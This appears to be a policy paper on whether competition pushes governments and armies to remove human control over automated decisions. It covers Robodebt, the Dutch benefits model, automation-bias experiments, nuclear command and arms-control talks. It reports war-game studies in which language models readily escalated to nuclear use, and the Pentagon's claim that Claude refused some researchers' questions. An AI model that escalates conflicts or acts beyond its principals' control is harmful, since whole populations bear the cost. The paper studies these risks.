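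Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock studied why aid-funded reforms so often fail. They found that governments pass the laws and create the agencies that well-run countries have, and outsiders reward them for it, but the work of the state hardly changes. They call this isomorphic mimicry, comparing it to a harmless snake with the colours of a venomous one. In a study of budget reform in 31 African countries, Andrews found that governments had become better at preparing budgets than at carrying them out, and that their practice lagged behind their new laws and procedures. A lender's representative can read a new law in an afternoon but would need months to find out whether clerks follow it.

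Mimicry can make automation look more advanced than it is, since a government can announce an AI system that makes no decisions. It can also make human control look stronger than it is. A ministry might appoint an official to review every automated decision and present her to foreign visitors, but assign her more cases than she can read.

### What governments have deployed

In April 2026 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates announced one of the most ambitious plans. It promised to deliver half of government services within two years through AI agents, which pursue goals and make decisions with limited supervision. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI in two years* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, as saying that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". He added that the government would judge its departments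 partly by how quickly they adopted AI. Officials therefore have a reason to automate even if automation does not improve their service and no other country is doing it.

The official wording was more cautious by November, when the cabinet approved a strategy. The state news agency WAM reported in *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) that the government wants half of its operations, services and procedures to move to models "supported by Agentic AI". That phrase could cover an agent that refuses a permit by itself or one that drafts a letter for a clerk. Mohamed Roushdy, the chief information officer of a finance company, had told Computer Weekly (*UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*) that the government could reach 50 per cent if AI-assisted services counted. He thought problems of trust and accountability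 still limited fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

Another of the cabinet's targets is to improve the quality and accuracy of government work by 90 per cent. If this means making 90 per cent more correct decisions from the same number of cases, no office that already decides more than 53 per cent of cases correctly can achieve it. Departments will find it much easier to prove that they adopted AI quickly than that they met this target.

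The best-known part of the plan is Mira, an assistant that people will be able to use from March 2027. The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) reports that Mira will start with work permits, passports, health care and education. WAM's account of the strategy gives targets for speed, staff training and secure computing, but does not name anyone who can overturn an agent's decision. Huda Al Hashimi, a senior official, describes the approach as "Human leads, AI enables" in *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). That description leaves open what a foreign worker can do if an agent wrongly refuses his permit, and whether he can do it before he loses his job.

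The UAE government says that it wants lower costs and faster services, but prestige is at least as prominent. Sheikh Mohammed said that the UAE would be the first government to operate on such a scale through autonomous systems. The minister in charge, Mohammad Al Gergawi, called the project an effort to build "the world's best government", according to The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government*. Computer Weekly also presents the investment as a way to compete with other countries. But this rivalry is over rank and investment, and a country that comes third loses much less than one defeated in a war.

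Professional norms may spread the approach further. WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026) lists nine companies, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle and Accenture, that will help train Emirati officials. These companies also sell to many other governments and can bring them the same ideas about good administration before anyone knows how the Emirati agents performed.

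Albania announced far more automation than it put into practice. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI "minister" called Diella as the answer to corruption in public contracts. He said at first that it would award all public tenders. But Manila Bulletin's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025) reports that the presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and running it. He also told critics that he was not delegating final decisions, according to El País's *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026). An Albanian computing expert told the German broadcaster DW that Diella was "just a chatbot", and DW found no evidence that it had a real decision-making role.

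More than a year later, Rama announced that work on the new procurement system could begin. In the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he says Diella will assemble each company's file from more than forty public registers, so firms will no longer have to collect the documents themselves. It will also help with technical specifications, price limits and bid evaluation. The government says people will still make the decisions, so officials could reject Diella's advice.

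Albania appears to have made procurement more competitive without the help of an AI minister. Rama says that the share of procedures negotiated directly, without competition, fell from 31 per cent in 2012 to 2.4 per cent in the most recent full year. If so, nearly all of the possible improvement on this measure came before Diella was involved.

The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, gives cost as a reason here too, alongside automation and transparency, in the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. But Albania also wants to join the European Union by 2030, and the EU requires it to reduce corruption first. In DiMaggio and Powell's terms, this requirement is coercion, though Albania chose to apply. Rama also wants prestige, since he wants the system to be a model for the region.

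McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* argues that Albania has adopted the symbol of digital government without the institutions that make it work elsewhere. Some evidence supports this. Albania has put 95 per cent of its public services online, but this does not seem to have reduced corruption yet, according to The Brussels Times' *After meeting benchmarks for the EU's fundamentals cluster, what's next for Albania?*. El País reports that anti-corruption prosecutors placed the two heads of the agency that built Diella under house arrest, in a case that includes allegations of rigged tenders. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, reasonably thought in February 2026 that it was too early to judge Diella. An AI adviser could still make tenders harder to rig, as long as the people who run it are not involved in the rigging.

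The British government puts more emphasis on cost. In January 2025 it estimated that the public sector could save £45 billion a year through fuller use of digital technology. One of its new tools, Consult, sorts the public's replies to government consultations into themes, which officials can check and correct before ministers make decisions. After a trial on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, the government said that Consult's results were nearly identical to those of human analysts. It estimated that Consult could save 75,000 days of work a year, worth about £20 million. That is less than a two-thousandth of £45 billion, so a government that wants the larger saving will be tempted to automate much more than the sorting of consultation replies.

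### Two systems that governments withdrew

Australia had already tried to save money by automating a more consequential task. Between 2015 and 2019 its welfare agency used a scheme now known as Robodebt to find people it had supposedly overpaid. The software compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where it lacked details, it divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

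Averaging gives the wrong result for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed benefits. Averaging would show her earning A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits and produce a debt, although she had reported everything correctly. Officers had previously checked such cases with employers, but under Robodebt the agency told people to prove the figures wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before. At the peak it was sending about 20,000 letters a week, whereas it had previously reviewed about 20,000 cases a year by hand.

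On the scale used earlier, Robodebt acted unless a person stopped it, and that person was the one accused of owing money. The government raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people. It stopped relying on averaging in November 2019, as a legal challenge reached court, and later repaid about A$750 million. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law. Officials could have stopped Robodebt at any time but for years chose not to. They had expected it to save more than a billion dollars, but in 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million in compensation.

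The Dutch childcare-benefits case involved more human judgment, but this did little to help the victims. From 2013 the tax authority used a model that learned from past cases to select applications likely to contain errors or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that having a nationality other than Dutch could raise an applicant's risk score. An official then reviewed the high-scoring applications, but had little basis for disagreeing with the scores because the system did not explain them.

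The worst harm came after the review. Officials often demanded the whole year's benefit back because of a small mistake, such as a missing signature, and families could suddenly owe tens of thousands of euros. Officials were this severe because of how they read the law, and the highest administrative court upheld their reading until 2019. The model helped to decide whom they investigated. The government has since recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims, and the cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. Two months later the prime minister's party came first in the election and he kept his job, so elections are not a very reliable check on bad administration either.

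| System | What the machine does | Who can overturn it | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emirati agents | Planned to handle permits and other services, with an unclear share of final decisions | The published strategy does not name anyone | Prestige, speed and cost |
| Diella, Albania | Answers questions; planned to help with tenders | Officials and the prime minister | Corruption, EU membership, prestige and cost |
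| Consult, Britain | Sorts consultation replies | Officials | Cost |
| Robodebt, Australia | Calculated debts from averaged income | Officials, but in practice the accused had to disprove the debt | Cost |
| Dutch risk model | Selected benefit applications for review | Officials, who did not know the reasons for a score | Fraud |

Australia and the Netherlands gave up these systems, and Australian officers went back to checking payslips, but neither country lost territory, trade or influence to a rival. Even if every Robodebt claim had been valid, the total would have been about 0.1 per cent of Australia's national income for one year. These governments therefore had time to adjust, which an army may not have in the first hours of a war. They had also adopted the systems to save money and catch fraud, not because competition forced them to.

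Other governments might find it harder to abandon a faulty system. Both countries had independent courts, journalists and parliaments, and it still took them years to stop. A government without these might never learn how many of the debts it claimed were false. Both countries also still had officials who knew how to handle a case. A ministry that has dismissed most of its clerks may keep a bad system because it has come to depend on it in the way Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

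In the long run, Tilly's indirect route could also make competition matter more than it did in these two cases. A country that spends 2 per cent of its national income on defence could raise its military budget by half if cheaper administration saved it 1 per cent of national income. A frightened neighbour might then feel it had to automate its own offices.

But nearly all of that saving would come from automating the work, and very little from removing people's power to correct it. Suppose one applicant in twenty appeals, and the agency suspends each contested decision while a clerk reconsiders it at the full cost of the old procedure. If the machine's own costs are small, the government still saves almost 95 per cent of what it used to spend on deciding cases. Abolishing appeals would save only the last 5 per cent, and both Australia and the Netherlands ended up paying far more than that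 for mistakes they had failed to correct in time.

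## Experiments and surveys on what human control costs

A government office can get most of the savings from automation while people keep the power to correct the machine. Researchers can more easily test whether it can also get most of the accuracy, because they can have people and machines do the same task separately and then together.

### When a human reviewer helps

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments of this kind, published between January 2020 and June 2023. The participants included doctors, students and people hired online. In nearly all the experiments, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. Comparing the accuracy of these decisions with that of the AI alone gives a rough measure of how much more or less accurate decisions would be without human control.

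The table gives the results in Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores, measured in standard deviations. A positive number means people and AI together did better than the baseline.

| Experiments included | Baseline | Effect of combining people and AI (g) |
|---|---|---|
| All | People alone | +0.64 |
| All | Whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| Those where AI did better alone | AI alone | −0.54 |
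| Those where people did better alone | People alone | +0.46 |
| Choosing between fixed options | Whichever did better alone | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | Whichever did better alone | +0.19, too uncertain to distinguish from zero |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.54 means that the AI alone would outscore the AI with a person about 65 per cent of the time. Removing the person would therefore bring a moderate advantage on tasks where the AI is the better judge, and a loss on tasks where the person is better. But results varied so much between experiments that these averages are a poor guide to any particular task.

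Vaccaro and colleagues describe one team that used the same experimental design on two tasks and found that adding people to an AI lowered accuracy on one and raised it on the other. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent, four points below the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent, 17 points above the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the AI.

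A more accurate machine is harder for a reviewer to improve on. Suppose a machine gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and a reviewer corrects half of its 100 mistakes. She improves the total only if she wrongly overrules fewer than 50 of the 900 correct answers, or one in 18. If the machine gets 990 right and she still corrects half of its mistakes, she must wrongly overrule fewer than five correct answers, or one in 198. AI has improved a great deal since these experiments, so reviewers probably lower accuracy on more tasks now.

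But a score gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose the first machine recommends 1,000 targets, 900 of them valid, and an officer can only approve or reject each one. He rejects half of the 100 invalid targets and a tenth of the valid ones. His review raises total mistakes from 100 to 140, because he rejects 90 valid targets, but it cuts wrongful strikes from 100 to 50. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to hit the wrong target than to miss the right one, which is a matter of judgment in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense.

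Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving people and machines different parts of a task instead of having both make the whole decision. Only three of the experiments tried this, and the average result was positive (0.22) but very uncertain. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, is sceptical of this approach, which American and British military planners already favour. She cites research showing that replacing a person's weaknesses with a machine's strengths creates new weaknesses. For example, people find it hard to stay alert while watching a machine that seldom fails.

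### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is good. Both make human control less valuable, because an officer with either bias is worse at judging when to overrule the machine.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave them advice that was randomly right or wrong, and they could change their answer. After advice from the AI, about 20 per cent of people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer, compared with 25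 per cent of those with a little more and 16 per cent of those with the most.

Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, though, because a person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing between two possible answers.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were 25 or younger. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8 per cent of the time and the others about 18 per cent. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

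The cadets' training may explain the gap, but the comparison can't establish this. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become far more familiar. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The cadets were also still students, and the test only had them look at pictures. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with mid-career officers, who may have different habits.

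The experiment is less informative about algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make distrust far more common than excessive trust. But this figure seems to include participants whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues describe an analysis limited to advice that contradicted the first answer, but they count 1,592 trials for the public. This is close to the 1,580 or so expected if they had included every easier trial with AI advice (702 people, five trials each, 45 per cent of them with AI).

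Aversion to automated advice can be dangerous. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The cadets sensibly changed their answers more often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent). The description made almost no difference to the public's answers. But the adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate than the other. Training officers to trust tested machines helps only if the tests are honest, and a company that exaggerated its results might mislead such officers more than anyone else.

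Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Bode adds that people defer to machines more under the pressure and stress typical of war. Human control is therefore likely to be weakest when the machine is usually right and time is short. Removing the officer who approves the machine's decisions would then save a few seconds and his salary but hardly change the decisions, since he was already approving nearly all of them.

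Human review that catches mistakes takes longer. Vaccaro and colleagues found that having the AI explain its answer or state its confidence made no significant difference to the results. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that automation bias falls most when the design makes people check the answer independently. But this takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons for using the machine.

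### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied how large language models, AI systems that learn from and produce text, behave when they play national leaders or advise them. They looked at behavior rather than accuracy because nobody can mark a government's decisions in a crisis as right or wrong the way an experimenter can mark an answer about a picture of an aircraft.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for invented nations. As Fujimoto and Benz recount, all five escalated at first, though peaceful actions were more common than hostile ones and nuclear attacks were rare. In another early study, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models in a simulated crisis between the United States and China could be more aggressive than human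 national security experts. Developers have since replaced all these models.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from about thirty actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because a random accident in the simulation turned a lesser nuclear action into the most extreme one. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

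The rules partly explain these results. In each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a side with enough territory won. Deaths did not affect who won. The rules therefore tended to make a cautious side lose territory. People might also have escalated under these rules, but Payne did not have people play the same games, so there is no way to tell.

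The effect of deadlines is more worrying, because it appeared in one model under the same rules. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and never won. In games with one, it used them every time and won 75 per cent. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be the only cause. Even so, an army that had tested GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would have thought it much less aggressive than it was in the other games.

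Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much more restraint when they asked models single questions in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, half about escalation and the rest about acquiring or limiting nuclear weapons. Eight models recommended actions from fixed lists of options. Jensen and colleagues varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but threatening to use them 8 to 22 per cent of the time.

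The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Payne's games lasted nearly 16 turns on average, and both players made a choice each turn. If each choice independently had a 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 per cent of the games would include it. A tendency that looks negligible in a single answer can therefore be dangerous over a long crisis. The rules and deadlines probably explain much of the remaining difference.

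The models were also inconsistent. In the escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and something milder in others. The models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of this gap could reflect real differences in strategy. Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, and the experts might also have disagreed with one another.

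### Why a machine that escalates can be a disadvantage

In the duel between two guns described earlier, firing quickly was an advantage because only one side could survive. In a nuclear crisis both sides can lose, so a machine that escalates readily may harm the state that uses it. In Payne's games, opponents reduced their level of escalation after only a quarter of nuclear moves, which ranged from alerts to strikes. If the other three-quarters make the crisis worse, a nuclear move benefits a state on average only when the gain from success is more than three times the loss from failure. A government that let a machine prone to escalation act alone could enter wars that its leaders would have avoided.

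Inconsistent answers make delegation even riskier. A president who gets alarming advice from a machine can ask it again, or ask a general. If she lets the machine act on its first answer, she loses that chance, and she can't know in advance what the answer will be.

A serious counterargument is that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because people then have less power to back down. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz that suggest this. If so, giving up control would itself give a state an advantage, even if the machine was no faster or more accurate than an officer. A rival that would have tested a human leader's nerve might give way to a machine that nobody could call off.

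This advantage exists only if the rival knows about the machine and believes it cannot be stopped, so a secret order to remove human control would not deter anyone. It also disappears if both sides remove human control. When two copies of Claude played each other in Payne's simulation, both usually treated the other's threats as credible, and they reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. That was a single game, but it illustrates how credible threats can speed up a crisis when neither side will yield.

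### Opponents who adapt

In all the experiments on accuracy described here, the task stayed the same throughout. In war, the enemy would try to learn which features the AI relied on and disguise its aircraft accordingly, which could reverse a laboratory result.

Suppose a machine identifies 95 per cent of targets correctly and officers identify 85 per cent. The enemy then finds a decoy that always fools the machine but fools officers only half the time, and uses it in a fifth of cases. The machine's accuracy falls to 76 per cent, slightly below the officers' 78. The army might retrain the machine within a month and restore its lead. Or the enemy might send so many decoys that the officers have no time to look properly. A laboratory experiment can measure whether the machine or the officers are more accurate at one stage of this contest, but not which will be more accurate when the war is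 decided.

Laboratory tasks also tend to leave out rare events. Some of the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed used as many as 500 images. If a case like Petrov's false alarm came up once in 10,000 decisions, a test of 500 would have about a 5 per cent chance of including one. A machine could therefore outperform people in nearly every test and still be the worse choice where one mistake would be catastrophic.

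### What soldiers and the public think

States might remove human control even if doing so brings little advantage, because officers and voters believe it would help. In the surveys accompanying the aircraft task, Kahn and colleagues asked whether AI is more accurate than people. Young members of the public were more likely to agree than disagree, by about 27 percentage points, while cadets were more likely to disagree, by about seven points. The cadets were more excited about AI than the public but also more worried about its dangers.

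Kahn and colleagues also summarize research by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow on attitudes in the US military. Some respondents trusted AI in principle but were conservative about how the military should use and oversee it. Soldiers with such views could slow the removal of human control if their government listened to them.

These are opinions about AI in general, and an officer who prefers to keep people in control might change her mind if a rival gave up that control. A survey could test this by giving randomly chosen groups different news about the rival. One group would be told that the rival had won a battle with weapons that people could not call back, another that it was about to introduce such weapons, and a third that most armies already had them. A rise in support for such weapons would be evidence of imitation in the first group, anticipation in the second, and socialization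 in the third.

If support rose only after the rival's victory, governments might have years to wait for proof. If it rose just as much after news of the rival's plans, a rumour could be enough to raise it. Either result would call for some caution, because survey respondents don't have to pay for or command the weapons, and the officials who write an army's standing orders rarely consult the public.

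## Rules and agreements to keep people in control

Many governments have adopted rules or made promises to keep people in charge of weapons. If competition forces states to give up human control, these commitments should fail wherever keeping them puts a state at a serious disadvantage. Sceptics expect this because they think a state keeps such a rule only if restraint weakens it little, or if it can check that its rivals are keeping the rule too. Others think, in line with Wendt's account of imitation, that rules can change what counts as success, so that an army that won with weapons nobody can call back might lose allies and find few imitators. The best test is a rule that puts the states keeping it at a serious disadvantage and is hard to check, because only people who hold the second view would expect it to last.

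### Nuclear command

A nuclear missile fired from another continent arrives in about half an hour, and one fired from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. A president may therefore have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real.

The Soviet Union responded in the 1980s with Perimeter, often called "dead hand". In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most accounts, Perimeter monitored for signs of a nuclear attack and then tried to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it transferred launch authority to local commanders and fired rockets that broadcast the order. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command, later said that leaders first had to switch the system on in a crisis, and that a small crew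 in a bunker made the final decision.

If Yarynich was right, Perimeter automated the detection of an attack and the delivery of an order but left the decision to people, which makes it a weak precedent for letting a machine start a nuclear war. Yarynich thought it made nuclear war less likely, because a leader who knows that others will retaliate if he dies can wait to find out whether an alarm is false. The American system for sending launch orders also automated delivery, but only after a person had activated it.

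Horowitz thinks that restraint depends mainly on a state's confidence in its second strike, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy 95 of a state's 100 missiles. If its leaders wait to confirm a warning, they may have only five left. If 40 of the missiles are on submarines that the enemy can't find, they will have at least 40 left, so they lose much less by waiting.

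Automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons would be extremely dangerous. If an automatic system had a one in 1,000 chance each year of launching because of a false alarm, the chance of an accidental launch within fifty years would be about 5 per cent. If all nine nuclear-armed states had such a system, the chance of at least one accidental launch in that time would be about 36 per cent. Leaders also have a selfish reason to keep making the decision themselves, since they want to control how far a war escalates.

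The nuclear case therefore mostly supports the sceptics, because human control has lasted where giving it up would bring little advantage and enormous risk. It also suggests how restraint could fail. Horowitz warns that AI could help states track submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would make their rivals less confident that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack.

So far, rivals have not simply copied one another's nuclear automation. Vladimir Putin announced in 2018 that Russia was developing a nuclear-armed uncrewed underwater vehicle, now called Poseidon, and Russian sources have also discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. But the United States decided not to make its new B-21 bomber uncrewed, and in 2022 it declared that a person would remain involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

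When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a significant step for China, which has long resisted nuclear arms control talks with the United States. But the statement did not define control or provide for inspections, and neither government had to give up anything it was known to want.

The statement was not a treaty, and Biden has since left office. The principle has some support in American law. In December 2024, Congress made it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for people to act in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. International support is weaker. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. *Trump, Xi, Putin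 agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) describes four points in it, none of which concerns AI. The leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a date. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### The American rule on autonomous weapons

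The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack. A commander might exercise enough judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. The directive could therefore permit a weapon that, on the scale used earlier, acts beyond timely correction.

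The directive mainly controls how the Pentagon approves new weapons. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 but kept the standard of appropriate human judgment.

Two exceptions to the senior review fit the sceptics' view. Supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, such as the Phalanx, are exempt, and these are the weapons for which waiting would be most dangerous. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, so officials can most easily set this safeguard aside when competition is most intense.

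A defense secretary can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills intended to preserve human judgment and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI. Congress had not passed them by late November (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). On 30 September Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The directive does not limit how many autonomous weapons the armed forces may have, so this expansion need not violate it.

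### Summits and the Geneva talks

Many countries support international rules, but few of those with the strongest armies do. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, about 35 of 85 governments endorsed a non-binding declaration on responsible use. Those endorsing it included Britain, France, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

The United States had endorsed a similar document at the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024, and had started a political declaration on military AI that about sixty countries endorsed. China was its main rival in both 2024 and 2026, but the US government had changed. Competition with China alone therefore can't explain why the United States withdrew its support, although the new government may have taken that competition more seriously.

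The main attempt to write binding rules on autonomous weapons takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Then, in October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations.

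The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and argued until early the next morning. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed the talks.

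The members eventually gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN secretary-general António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one.

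This failure is weak evidence of what most states want, because the treaty's 128 members decide by consensus. Even if each member independently had only a 1 per cent chance of objecting, all of them would agree only about 28 per cent of the time. It matters more that the objectors included some of the states whose armies others are most likely to copy.

Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the convention, so that no single state could block it. Governments did this to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997. More than 150 states still belong to that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

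The landmine treaty also shows what can happen to a rule when danger increases. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they would leave it. All five border Russia and had watched it invade Ukraine. They had accepted the ban while they felt fairly safe, and decided to leave when they thought mines might help them survive. The sceptics would expect this, but the other view better explains why many states that could have kept mines as a precaution remain in the treaty.

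### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned limits set by a supplier. Anthropic was willing to provide Claude for most military work, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough to operate such weapons without people, though he did not reject them in principle.

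The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It said it did not want to use AI for either of the excluded activities, but that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. In late February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally excluded the company from the Pentagon's supply chain under two laws.

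In August a federal court in California found the exclusion unlawful under one of these laws, which requires evidence of a bad motive. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other, by two votes to one. The majority ruled that this second law depends on what a supplier does rather than why, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

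According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a potential operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon argued that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this concern reasonable.

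The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' work for the department, but does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, based on its record in three major cases since 2018.

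Both sides had a reasonable concern about control. If a commander can't rely on a machine to carry out a lawful order, she does not fully control it. But if only the people giving a machine orders can stop it, nobody outside the chain of command can prevent a bad order. Anthropic's limits resembled the Soviet commissar's signature, since they gave someone outside the military command a way to block certain actions. Stalin eventually removed the commissar's check because he trusted his officers more, while the Pentagon wanted to remove Anthropic's limits because it did not trust the supplier.

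The case also resembles the earlier example of a ministry that drops suppliers whose weapons require an officer's consent. Anthropic showed that a company can keep a costly limit, but the limit had much less effect on the army, which could buy from someone else. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. It accepted lawful uses in general, but said the agreement also prohibited mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. If those protections work, the Pentagon objected more to Anthropic's power to enforce the limits than to the limits themselves. If they don't work, the Pentagon replaced a supplier that might refuse some uses with one that will allow them.

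Foreign competition explains only part of the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. Hegseth described military AI as a race, but a judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI. A government could have the same quarrel with a supplier even without a foreign rival.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China held their first dialogue on AI under their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The White House also announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid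 AI tensions* (2026).

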